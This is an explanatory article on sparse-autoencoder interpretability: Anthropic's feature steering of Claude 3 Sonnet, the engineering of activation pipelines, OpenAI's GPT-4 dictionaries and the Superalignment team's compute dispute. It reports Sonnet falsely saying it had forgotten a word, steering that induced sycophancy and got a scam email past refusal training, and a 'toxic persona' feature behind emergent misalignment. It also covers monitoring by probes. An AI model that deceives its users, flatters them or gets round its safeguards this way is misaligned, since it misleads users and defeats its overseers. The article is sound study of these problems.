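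Anthropic said it had neither told the model to play a part nor trained it on new data, and called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The edit changed only one feature in one layer, but it made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in answers to most questions, whether or not the bridge was relevant.

The demonstration was better evidence than the published examples in one respect, because people outside the team chose the questions. But it tested only one feature, which the team already knew how to use for steering. It couldn't show how many of the millions of other features would work as well, or whether a simpler method could have produced the same behavior.

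### Deception, sycophancy and the question of usefulness

The features that attracted the most serious interest were related to safety, such as those for security flaws in code, bias, deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. Many of them changed Sonnet's behavior when turned up. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Sonnet normally replied that the saying was old. With a feature for sycophantic praise set to five times its maximum, Sonnet called the user an unmatched genius. Turning up a feature for scam emails made Sonnet write a scam email, despite its training to refuse.

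In a case closer to a real safety use, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet said it had, though a transformer can't forget text that is still in its context. The researchers found that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they set this feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and said it couldn't forget it. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect.

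Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding that they had located dishonesty in Sonnet, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Sonnet was trained on many stories about betrayal and killer robots, so it would have been surprising if no features had represented them. The researchers said they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many of them plausibly could be.

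The team made one small comparison with a simpler method. For seven features, they built an ordinary steering vector from one or two examples of the concept and some contrasting ones. The simple vector worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. This is limited evidence that SAEs are better, because the team had picked seven features already known to work, gave the simple method very little data and tuned its strength by hand. They acknowledged that the simple method might do as well or better with more examples.

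The internal-conflict feature makes a stronger case for SAEs, because the team might not have thought to look for it. But it only suggests what SAEs might contribute, and some outside critics complained that Anthropic kept showing striking examples instead of testing SAEs on practical tasks. A fair test would be to choose a list of changes to a model's behavior in advance and then check whether SAEs could make them more effectively or with fewer resources than fine-tuning and other established methods. Researchers later ran similar tests, but they first had to wait for dictionaries they could use.

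Bloom thought it unproductive to criticize the paper for not proving that interpretability is useful, because its purpose was to test scale. Burget had also noticed few innovations beyond scale, and thought it good news that the existing techniques worked on a larger model but bad news that "none of the old challenges have gone away." Bloom's defense seems right about the paper, but it is less convincing for the publicity, in which Anthropic presented the work as a step toward safer models.

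### From the paper to the headlines

Anthropic's announcement, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, said the company had identified how "millions of concepts" are represented inside Sonnet. Anthropic was counting every live feature as a concept, but the team's comparison with neurons had covered a random sample of 100 features. Anthropic also concluded from the steering results that the features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. Templeton and colleagues, too, called steering compelling evidence for their interpretations, but they wrote that they had no agreed measure of success and that it was unclear whether their training objective captured what they cared about.

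Anthropic included the main caveats, telling readers that the features were a small subset of what Sonnet had learned, that finding a full set would be prohibitively expensive, that researchers still had to find the circuits that use the features, and that the safety benefit had yet to be shown. Some of these caveats carried over into press coverage. Axios ran the headline *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), but in its opening sentence it credited Anthropic with mapping "portions" of the model's mind. It wrote that the work raised the prospect of AI that "might some day" be easier to understand and control.

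A much bolder claim had already reached lawmakers. In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in an open letter to President Biden about AI regulation that advocates of safety rules often call AI models black boxes, but that "recent advancements" had "resolved this issue". According to *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, an online essay co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the firm later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament, and its partner Martin Casado made it at a US Senate forum. His statement for that forum, *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), is dated December 6.

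Some critics blamed this episode on how Anthropic promoted its research. *Scaling Monosemanticity* can't have been the cause, because it came out about six months after the letter. *Towards Monosemanticity* had appeared a month before the letter and may have inspired the claim, but the firm didn't specify which advances it meant, and a study of a one-layer model could not have supported the claim.

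Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Casado later retracted it, according to *Lies and deception*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely and a co-author. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, called the statement "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it. Yudkowsky and his co-author knew of no attempt by the firm or the other signatories to correct the record with either government.

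## Collecting, shuffling and storing the data: the infrastructure

When Anthropic called engineering the next main obstacle in 2023, much of the engineering it had in mind came down to moving data. To train a dictionary on a large model and then use it, a team has to:

1. run the model on a large amount of text and copy out the activation for every token at the chosen layer;
2. save the activations, with a record of which token each one came from;
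3. shuffle them;
4. train the dictionary, splitting it across many chips if it is too big for one;
5. find the passages that activate each feature most strongly;
6. give researchers access to the features and the model, and let them edit activations while the model runs.

The steps are simple on a small model. On a large one, the main trouble is that activations take up far more space than text. Suppose a model's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions and each number takes two bytes. One activation then takes 16 KB, about 4,000 times as much as the few letters of text it belongs to. The eight billion activations that Bricken and colleagues collected from their 512-neuron layer would fit in about 8 TB at this precision. Eight billion from the wider stream would need 131 TB. (Anthropic withheld the width of Claude 3 Sonnet. The figure of 8,192, used here and in later calculations, is an assumption,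 borrowed from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models.)

### Garcon

A researcher can load a small model onto one GPU from a notebook (an interactive document for running code) and attach short functions that copy activations as the model runs. There is no obvious way to do this when the model is spread over several computers. Anthropic's solution was Garcon, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described in *Garcon* (2021), more than two years before the Sonnet results.

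A researcher starts a Garcon server by giving it a name and the location of a saved model. The software detects how many GPUs the model needs and runs one process on each. One of these processes listens for the researcher's requests and passes them to the others. All the processes carry out each request together, and Garcon gathers the results and sends them back to the researcher's notebook.

Each model has a set of named points, such as the MLP activations in layer 4, where a researcher can attach a function. (These functions are called "probes" in Garcon, but they are unrelated to the classifiers usually called probes.) The function receives the activations at that point and can save them or return altered ones, which the model then uses for the rest of its computation. With a few lines of code, a researcher can set one neuron to zero and see how the output changes.

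Saving every intermediate value of a large model would produce an enormous amount of data, so Garcon keeps only what the researcher asks for. The function can also do calculations on the server. For example, to find the texts that most strongly activate each neuron in a layer, it keeps a running list of the top ten for each neuron as the model processes examples, possibly millions of them. Elhage and colleagues estimated that sending back the full activations for every example would be orders of magnitude slower.

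Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code, although it relied heavily on software Anthropic already had for running models on many machines. Its designers put flexibility ahead of speed. The team came to use it for essentially all its interpretability work, even on models small enough to load in a notebook, partly because researchers didn't have to wait for a model to load if a server was already running it. Outsiders couldn't use Garcon, which was tied to Anthropic's own model code. After leaving Anthropic, Neel Nanda, who had worked on Garcon, became frustrated with the public tools and wrote TransformerLens, an open-source library whose core features were heavily inspired by Garcon's interface.

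### Three billion activations overnight

An experiment may need activations from a few texts, but a dictionary needs billions of them, and then speed matters more than flexibility. Anthropic has published few details about this stage. In its job advert for interpretability engineers, Anthropic mentions a pipeline to collect and shuffle "petabytes of transformer activations". (A petabyte is 1,000 TB.)

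Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* gives a much more detailed account. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, captured activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang, an open-source inference server (software that runs a language model efficiently for many users at once). Inference servers get much of their speed by rearranging the work, which makes it harder to tell which activation belongs to which token.

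To keep the GPUs busy, the server merges tokens from unrelated requests into one long list. It also cuts long prompts into pieces that it processes separately. Suppose it can handle six tokens at a time and receives three documents with three, five and four tokens. The first batch will contain all of the first document and three tokens of the second. The next will contain the last two tokens of the second document and all of the third. The activations come out as two blocks of six rows, with no markers to show where each document begins. Goodfire's code has to use the server's scheduling records to work out that the first row of the second block is the fourth token of the second document.

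A mistake here would be easy to miss, because an SAE trains on the activations alone and would learn just as well with every label off by one. Someone would notice the error only when they looked up the text behind a feature and found the wrong words highlighted.

Splitting a model's weights across GPUs causes a different problem, because each GPU has only a partial result for part of each layer's computation. Kimi K2 needed eight GPUs in Goodfire's setup, so Goodfire captured the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results and added the MLP's output to it. At that point every GPU has the complete vector, so one copy is enough, and saving all eight would take eight times the storage.

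Goodfire's engineers also avoided capturing activations while the model was generating text. A model can process existing text many tokens at a time, but it generates new text one token at a time, which is much slower per token. To get activations from the model's own answers, researchers can generate the answers first and then run the finished text back through the model. Because Goodfire only needed to capture activations from existing text, it could leave out support for CUDA graphs. These are prerecorded sequences of GPU operations that mainly speed up generation, and it is difficult to insert a capture step into them.

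The GPUs also mustn't sit idle while data is written to disk. Goodfire's code first copies each block of activations to a reserved area of the GPU's own memory, which is fast, so the model can keep running. A separate thread then moves the block to the computer's main memory, and another splits it into documents, labels the tokens, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

Goodfire reported processing 14,000 tokens per second on each machine of eight GPUs. At that rate, ten machines would process three billion tokens in 5.95 hours, which matches the six hours Goodfire gave. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token, so the ten machines together had to write about 1.5 GB per second. At 100 tokens per second, the job would take 347 days, not the "over a year" Goodfire gave, but nobody would run it that slowly. A more useful comparison is with a simpler method on the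 same hardware, which Goodfire expected to take nearly a week. Finishing overnight instead makes it practical to repeat the run for another layer or a different mix of text.

Eighty GPUs for six hours is 480 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Collecting one layer's activations is therefore cheap even for a trillion-parameter model, once the software exists. Goodfire called this an initial pass, and three billion activations is fewer than half as many as Bricken and colleagues used for their one-layer model. Goodfire trained an SAE on the activations and found features it could steer with, but it described mainly the engineering and did not report how accurately the SAE reconstructs Kimi K2's activations.

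### Why the order matters

Activations leave the model in the order of the text, so neighboring activations usually come from the same document and share its language and subject. An SAE adjusts its weights after each batch of activations. If a whole batch came from one article about earthquakes, the adjustment would mostly fit the SAE to that subject, and the next batch would shift the weights in another direction. In the extreme case, the SAE would learn no more from a batch of 64 identical activations than from a single one, but processing them would take 64 times the computation. Shuffling turns each batch into a small random sample of the whole dataset. Strad's notes on a discussion among Anthropic's researchers, *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability*, give the same basic reason for shuffling, that the model shouldn't learn anything from the order of the data.

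Smaller projects often use a buffer instead. They collect activations from many texts in memory, draw from them at random, and refill the buffer when it is half empty. This mixes only the texts in the buffer, but that may be good enough, because imperfect mixing should mostly waste computing power without ruining the dictionary. A buffer also avoids the storage problem. However, the large model has to run again for every new dictionary, whereas a team can reuse saved activations for any number of training runs. Reuse matters for work like the Sonnet project, which needed many trial runs to establish its scaling laws.

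Anthropic shuffled everything, and described how in a June 2024 post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the post by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com, the team had 100 TB to shuffle. The figure is second-hand but believable, since 100 TB would hold about six billion activations of the assumed width. (Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, which covered every layer of two models, needed far more storage.)

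### Shuffling more data than fits in memory

Shuffling a dataset is trivial if it fits in a computer's memory. At 100 TB, Anthropic's team had to divide the work into jobs that each produced one chunk of the shuffled data. In the team's first method, each job read the entire dataset to assemble its chunk. This is easy to write and the jobs can run in parallel, but they reread the same data for every chunk. *Enterprise AI Analysis* describes the method as a bottleneck that lasted several days.

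With $D$ for the size of the dataset and $M$ for the amount one job can hold in memory, there are $D/M$ chunks, and the jobs together read

$$\frac{D}{M} \times D = \frac{D^2}{M}$$

Ten times as much data therefore means a hundred times as much reading.

Anthropic replaced this with a shuffle in several passes. The basic form has two:

- In the first pass, each job reads a different part of the dataset, once, and throws each activation at random onto one of $D/M$ piles.
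- In the second pass, each job reads one whole pile, which is now small enough to fit in memory, shuffles it and writes it out.

Each activation is equally likely to land in any pile and then in any position within that pile, so the result is as random as if one computer had shuffled the whole dataset at once. The jobs read the dataset only twice, regardless of its size.

Take 900 GB of activations and jobs that can each hold 100 GB. The first method has nine jobs that read 900 GB each, or 8.1 TB in total. The two-pass method reads 900 GB twice, or 1.8 TB, which is 4.5 times less. It does have to write the data twice instead of once, so counting both reading and writing, the saving falls to a factor of 2.5 (9 TB against 3.6 TB). At larger sizes, the extra writing hardly matters:

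| Dataset | Chunks of 100 GB | Data read, first method | Data read, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 GB | 9 | 8.1 TB | 1.8 TB |
| 100 TB | 1,000 | 100,000 TB | 200 TB |
| 1,000 TB | 10,000 | 10,000,000 TB | 2,000 TB |

The memory size is made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on it.

Shuffling in two passes also becomes slow when the dataset is large enough. At 1,000 TB, 10,000 jobs would each split their data among 10,000 piles, creating 100 million fragments of about 10 MB, and storage systems are slow at handling huge numbers of small files. Adding a third pass reduces the number of fragments. Each job first divides its data among 100 groups, a second round of jobs divides each group into 100 piles, and a third shuffles the piles. The jobs then read 3,000 TB instead of 2,000, but they create only about two million fragments, of about 1 GB each.

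### A dictionary larger than the model

The SAEs for small models fit on a single GPU, but according to Strad's notes, those for commercial models did not, so the team had to decide how to distribute the parameters.

The largest Sonnet dictionary had 33,554,432 features. At two weights per feature for each of the assumed 8,192 dimensions, that comes to

$$33{,}554{,}432 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 550 \text{ billion weights}$$

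The dictionary covers only one layer, yet it would be about three times the size of GPT-3. If Sonnet's stream is half or twice as wide as assumed, the dictionary's size halves or doubles. At two bytes per weight, the weights would take up 1.1 TB, which requires 14 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Training takes more memory, because the usual methods also store a gradient, two running averages and a more precise copy of each weight. At a typical 16 bytes per weight, the total is 8.8 TB, or 110 GPUs, not counting memory for the data.

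One natural way to divide such a dictionary is by feature. With 128 GPUs, each would hold 262,144 features. Every GPU receives the same activations, calculates how active its own features are, and adds up their contribution to the reconstruction. The GPUs then sum their contributions, compare the total with the original activation, and adjust their own weights. For each token, they only have to exchange vectors as wide as the residual stream, however many features the dictionary has.

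Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, so an ordinary decoder would spend nearly all its time multiplying by zero. OpenAI avoided this with specialized GPU code (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*). The encoder in a standard SAE can't skip inactive features this way, because it has to calculate every feature to find out which ones are active.

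Anthropic's job advert compares the work to training a language model and speaks of stable training jobs "across thousands of chips".

### Top examples for millions of features

Researchers still name features mainly from the text that activates them most strongly. Anthropic's Goel, Kauvar and Turner call this the standard method. Garcon could keep a top-ten list for every neuron in a layer, but the Sonnet team had tens of millions of features. *Enterprise AI Analysis* reports that the team searched 100 million data points.

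If each data point is a token, a full table of features against tokens would have over three quadrillion entries for the largest dictionary, almost all of them zero. At 300 active features per token, at most 30 billion entries are nonzero, which is few enough for a team to store.

Anthropic split the work among many jobs and combined the results in several stages. This works because lists of a feature's ten strongest examples are easy to merge. If one job searches the first half of the text and another the second half, the ten strongest examples overall must be among the 20 they found. No job has to process all the text, and different jobs can handle different features. Researchers also need random samples of weaker activations to check whether a feature is as specific as its strongest examples suggest, and these samples can be merged in a similar way.

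Rare features are the hardest to name reliably. A feature that is active once in 12 million tokens would appear only about eight times in 100 million, so its "top ten" would include every example in the sample. A person or a model naming that feature would have very little evidence, and no other examples on which to test the name.

### Running the model with edited activations

Researchers also need to run the model with a feature turned up or down. In the steering method that Templeton and colleagues used, everything except the edited feature cancels out, so setting feature $i$ to a value $v$ changes the activation $x$ to

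$$x' = x + (v - f_i(x))\,W_{\mathrm{dec},i}$$

In the made-up example from the first section, the activation was (3, 4, 1) and the Golden Gate Bridge feature had a strength of 5. Setting that strength to 50 adds 45 times the feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), to the activation, which becomes (30, 40, 1).

The server needs only the feature's encoder weights, bias and direction to make this edit. At the assumed width, these are 16,385 of the dictionary's 550 billion numbers, so a company can put a model like Golden Gate Claude online without running the dictionary.

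Monitoring every feature while the model runs would take more computation than running the model itself. The encoder would need about 275 billion multiplications per token, while a 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 70 billion. Even if the team dropped the dead features and kept only the 12 million live ones, the encoder would still need more multiplications than the model. So it makes sense to search for features on stored data and load only the interesting ones for live use.

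Steering brings back the problems that Goodfire could avoid when it was only collecting data. The model has to generate text one token at a time, and if several researchers share a server, it may merge their requests into one batch, so each edit must reach only the rows it was meant for. Goodfire built its steering on top of the capture code and could turn features up or down while Kimi K2 was writing its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team runs its own customized inference software, and the advert lists a system for applying such edits at scale, similar in concept to Golden Gate Claude but for safety research.

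### Quick code or a proper rebuild

Anthropic's first shuffle was probably the right choice at the time, though it looks wasteful in hindsight. A better method reads 4.5 times less data with nine chunks and 500 times less with 1,000. With nine chunks, writing that method could easily have taken an engineer longer than it saved. According to Strad's notes, shuffling delayed the team's experiments more and more, until it was worth stopping to design a new method.

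Strad also reports that the researchers considered it important to predict which code they would throw away after one experiment and which they would keep for years. If they guessed wrong, either slow code would delay every later experiment or they would waste effort polishing code for an idea they abandoned. Garcon took modest effort to build and remained useful when researchers moved from neurons to SAE features, because it made few assumptions about what they would want to measure. The advert still lists it as a project for new engineers. Goodfire instead limited its effort by supporting only the one mode of the inference server that it needed.

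The parts of the pipeline that serve only dictionary training are the riskier investment, because the method may fall out of use. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), published by Goodfire, argued that MLP neurons are sparse, predictable and easy enough to describe that researchers can study them directly. If that is right, a team could do without the dictionary and the 100 TB shuffle needed to train it, but it would still have to capture activations, find top examples and edit the model as it runs.

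Those remaining parts also have to be more dependable than before. Anthropic now wants its engineers to help bring interpretability into safety audits of new models, and warns in the advert of "real deadlines and high reliability expectations". In an audit, a mislabeled token could lead the team to the wrong conclusion about a model the company is about to release, whereas in an exploratory study it wastes some of a researcher's time.

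## OpenAI's sparse autoencoders for GPT-4 and the end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI was training large dictionaries at about the same time as Anthropic, but in a team with a much broader purpose. On July 5, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would have four years to work out how people could control AI systems far smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

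The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. Before relying on that system, the team would have to check it, partly by using automated interpretability to search its internals for problems. Six of the nine people who wrote OpenAI's later paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had already co-written its work on automatically explaining GPT-2's neurons.

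### The 20% pledge

OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quoted a source who said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

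In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Sutskever formally left the company in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days, writing on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. On May 17 Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI reassigned the about 25 people who were still on it.

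Kahn's article appeared four days later, on the same day as Anthropic's Sonnet results. Six people familiar with the team said its compute had never come near 20%, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra GPUs between quarterly budgets. Five said the problem got worse after November, while one said it had existed from the start. All spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Tech Brew, summarizing a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, put the team's share of compute at about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

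OpenAI said little about the dispute. Neither the company nor the two executives the sources named responded to Kahn. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's posts by thanking him and promising to keep raising the level of safety work, with more emphasis on testing models in development. Kahn reported no denial from them about the compute. According to Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had folded the dissolved team's researchers into its broader research arm.

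There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team itself never got the promised 20%, but the wording of the pledge gives OpenAI a partial defense. The company promised the compute to a problem that it expected many teams to work on, so it could count work done by other teams or make up the difference by July 2027. A share of 1–2% fits the pledge only if most of the compute was meant to come in the last year. But OpenAI had also called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", and closed it with more than three of the four years left.

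### Keeping only the k largest activations

The SAE paper came out on June 6, 2024, less than three weeks after news of the team's dissolution. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, with 16 million features, on GPT-4's residual stream activations for 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from five-sixths of the way through the layers, where they expected to find many features that weren't yet specialized for predicting the next token. They ran many of the smaller experiments on GPT-2 small.

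Their main change to the SAE was a rule called TopK, which other researchers had proposed in 2013. The encoder gives every feature a score, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}})\big)$$

Because the rule itself guarantees sparsity, the loss no longer needs a penalty and is just the squared reconstruction error, $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$.

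In the made-up Golden Gate Bridge example from the first section, the five features have scores of −1, 0, 5, 1 and −1 after the biases are added. With $k = 2$, TopK keeps "Golden Gate Bridge" at 5 and "question" at 1, and the reconstruction is perfect. The standard SAE with λ = 1 did best by lowering these strengths to 4.5 and 0.5. TopK avoids this shrinkage because its loss has no term that favors smaller activations. With $k = 1$, it would still drop "question", so the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy remains.

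TopK also makes experiments easier to run, because a team can choose the number of active features in advance instead of guessing a value of λ, training the SAE and then seeing how many features are active. It can then compare dictionaries of different sizes at exactly the same sparsity. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave more accurate reconstructions than the standard SAE at the same sparsity, and that the gap widened as the dictionaries grew. TopK performed about as well as Google DeepMind's gated SAE, which separates choosing which features are active from estimating how strong they are.

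One drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ features, though a comma presumably needs fewer than a technical term. The dictionaries also become fitted to the $k$ used in training. When the researchers allowed many more active features afterward, the reconstruction got worse. Training on two values of $k$ at once fixed this, though it slightly reduced accuracy.

### Reviving dead features

A feature that never makes the top $k$ has no effect on the reconstruction, so ordinary training never adjusts it. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died. They used two remedies. First, they started each feature with its encoder and decoder pointing in the same direction, so that it detected what it would add to the reconstruction. Second, they gave the dead features a separate job. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activation that the live features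 miss, the highest-scoring dead features (typically 512 of them) try to reproduce it, and their attempt is $\hat{e}$. The full loss is then

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

A dead feature that learns something useful this way can later rank in the top $k$. The extra term increased training compute by only about 10%.

Only 7% of the features in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Sonnet by the same test. OpenAI therefore had about 15 million live features to Anthropic's 12 million, from a dictionary half the size. TopK probably contributed little to the low share of dead features, because the standard SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained for comparison, using other remedies for the problem, also had few. The result was still an engineering improvement of the kind Anthropic's team had said it expected.

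### Sparse kernels and the cost of the run

Each training step for an SAE involves six large matrix multiplications. OpenAI's kernels, specialized GPU programs that skip inactive features, avoid most of the work in all of them except the one that computes the encoder's scores. In theory, this makes training up to six times faster. The team split the largest dictionary into 512 parts. TopK made this harder because the $k$ features it keeps must have the highest scores across all the parts, so the GPUs must exchange candidates before they can rebuild the activation. At the largest sizes, a simple implementation could be ten times slower than the optimized one.

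OpenAI hasn't published the width of GPT-4's residual stream. At the width of 8,192 assumed earlier, scoring 16 million features on 40 billion tokens would take about $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations. That would take 512 GPUs about two and a half days if each sustained 100 trillion operations per second. The rest of the training, the trial runs and running GPT-4 would add to this, but the job is still modest for a company that trains frontier models.

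Even so, Gao and colleagues wrote that "compute constraints" had kept them from training this dictionary to convergence, the point at which further training stops helping. They didn't link this to the team's budget, and most AI researchers could say something similar, but their remark is consistent with what Kahn's sources described.

### What the scaling laws predicted

The Sonnet team had studied how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute. Gao and colleagues did this too, but thought it was arguably the wrong goal because researchers want the features rather than the reconstruction. They therefore also trained dictionaries to convergence. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of features to the power of 0.65, so ten times as many features need about 4.5 times as many tokens and about 45 times as much compute.

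OpenAI thought that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. If the scaling trend held, training an autoencoder with a billion features to convergence would take roughly 900 times as much compute as training one with 16 million, and a trillion features would take about 80 million times as much. These estimates are optimistic because, as Gao and colleagues pointed out, the trend must eventually break. If the number of training tokens keeps growing more slowly than the number of features, each feature will end up with almost no training examples.

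They also fitted a formula for the error of a converged GPT-4 dictionary with $n$ features, of which $k$ are active per token:

$$e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

An error of 100% means doing no better than always guessing the average activation. Putting in some values gives:

| Active features per token | 1 million features | 16 million features | No limit on features |
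|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 28% | 23% | 18% |

The last column comes from the second term, which doesn't shrink however large the dictionary gets. This surprised the researchers, since a large enough dictionary can in principle reproduce any activation. They didn't fully understand the cause, but guessed that activations contain some unstructured noise, or a kind of structure that sparse features capture badly. The column is an extrapolation far beyond any dictionary they trained. If it is roughly right, scaling the same method wouldn't remove most of the error that remained at 16 million features. The researchers also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

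### GPT-4 with a tenth of the training compute

Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations to test whether the part missing from them affected the model's predictions. Earlier teams had run the same kind of test on small models.

Earlier papers had scored this test on a scale from 0%, for a model with the activations set to zero, to 100%, for the unaltered model. The 16-million-feature dictionary scored 98.2%. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model's predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If GPT-4's prediction loss were 2 normally and 10 with the stream zeroed, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.14. Even a gap that small can take much more compute to close, because language models improve slowly as compute increases.

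Gao and colleagues therefore estimated how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstructions, and found that it was 10% of what GPT-4 had used. This figure is more informative than the 98.2% that the same dictionary scores on the other scale. Anyone who studied GPT-4 through this dictionary would in effect be studying a noticeably weaker model, and the abilities that set GPT-4 apart might be in the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Without a comparable figure for Sonnet, one can't tell which company's dictionary was more faithful.

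### Whether the features meant anything

Gao and colleagues warned against treating accuracy and sparsity as the goal. An infinitely large dictionary with a separate feature for each possible activation could reproduce every activation perfectly with one active feature per token, but nobody would learn anything from it.

So they added other tests. In one, they took 61 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a passage was in a particular language, and looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer to each. In another, they removed one GPT-2 feature at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over the model's predictions. Removing a feature affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible outputs, compared with 60% for removing one of the stream's own coordinates. Results on these tests generally improved as the dictionaries grew.

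Explaining the features was harder. OpenAI's 2023 scoring method could give high scores to explanations that were too broad, and Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. Checking properly for overly broad explanations with GPT-4 was too expensive, so they used a cheaper program that describes features as short patterns of tokens and misses anything more complicated.

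For GPT-4, they reported that a large fraction of randomly sampled feature activations did not yet have one clear meaning. They also used texts only 64 tokens long, which may have been too short for GPT-4's most interesting behavior to appear. OpenAI's public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), described the 16 million patterns as "oft-interpretable" and listed as a limitation that many features had no clear pattern. The announcement was more cautious than Anthropic's publicity two weeks earlier.

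### Who did the work and what outsiders got

The paper has nine authors, compared with 22 for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Leo Gao was the primary contributor and wrote the training code and most of the GPU software. Tom Dupré la Tour, Henk Tillman and Jeffrey Wu were the other core researchers, and Wu managed the project. Three more authors gave ideas and advice, among them Gabriel Goh, who suggested TopK. The last two, Sutskever and Leike, had led the team. Willison pointed out in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that both had left OpenAI within the previous month. The acknowledgments thank David Farhi for supporting the work after their departure.

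OpenAI released its training code, a full set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and a website where anyone could browse the texts that activate features in GPT-2 and GPT-4. Outsiders can also search the GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, under *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*. OpenAI kept the GPT-4 dictionary private, so outsiders could see examples of its features but couldn't use them to steer the model, test them on new text or repeat the substitution test. The training method probably mattered more than the dictionaries, because other teams could apply TopK and the remedy for dead features to any open-weight model.

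### What survived

OpenAI said in June 2024 that it hoped to use the features to monitor and steer its models, and planned to test this on its frontier models. That August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's researchers working on the safety of human-level AI had left. Leike went to Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). In 2025, he and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another former member of the Superalignment team, helped write Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

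But interpretability research continued at OpenAI, and some of the same people led it. Dupré la Tour was a lead author of *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which used SAEs to study a failure other researchers had found in GPT-4o. After being trained to write insecure code, the model also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI's team compared the model's features before and after such training and found several that had become more active, including one it called a "toxic persona". Turning this feature up made a normal model misbehave, and turning it down made a misaligned model behave better. The feature's activity could also help predict which models would show the problem.

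This was close to the practical use OpenAI had hoped for, since the SAE pointed to a cause that nobody had specified beforehand. Correcting the model was much simpler and did not require the SAE, because retraining it on a few hundred examples of good behavior was enough.

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Gao and other OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. This revived the older idea of building an interpretable model instead of decomposing an ordinary one after training. In one of these models, the circuit for choosing whether to close a Python string with a single or double quotation mark consisted of a few neurons and one attention head. But sparsity made the models less capable, and the researchers couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero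 weights while keeping them interpretable, so the method was far from ready for production models.

By October 2026 OpenAI was also using activation probes in its internal monitoring. Probes take little compute to run and don't need a dictionary. In an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Altman had said that OpenAI moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems after finding signs of misalignment in unreleased models.

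The program seems to have lost its sponsors more than its researchers when the team was dissolved. The team finished its paper, and at least two of the four core researchers went on to lead new projects at the company. The shortage of compute, which began before the dissolution, probably limited the GPT-4 dictionary more than the dissolution did. A surviving Superalignment team might have trained much larger dictionaries, but it had good reasons not to, based on its own scaling laws. The program more clearly lost people with enough influence to demand resources. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with the standing to argue successfully for its compute.

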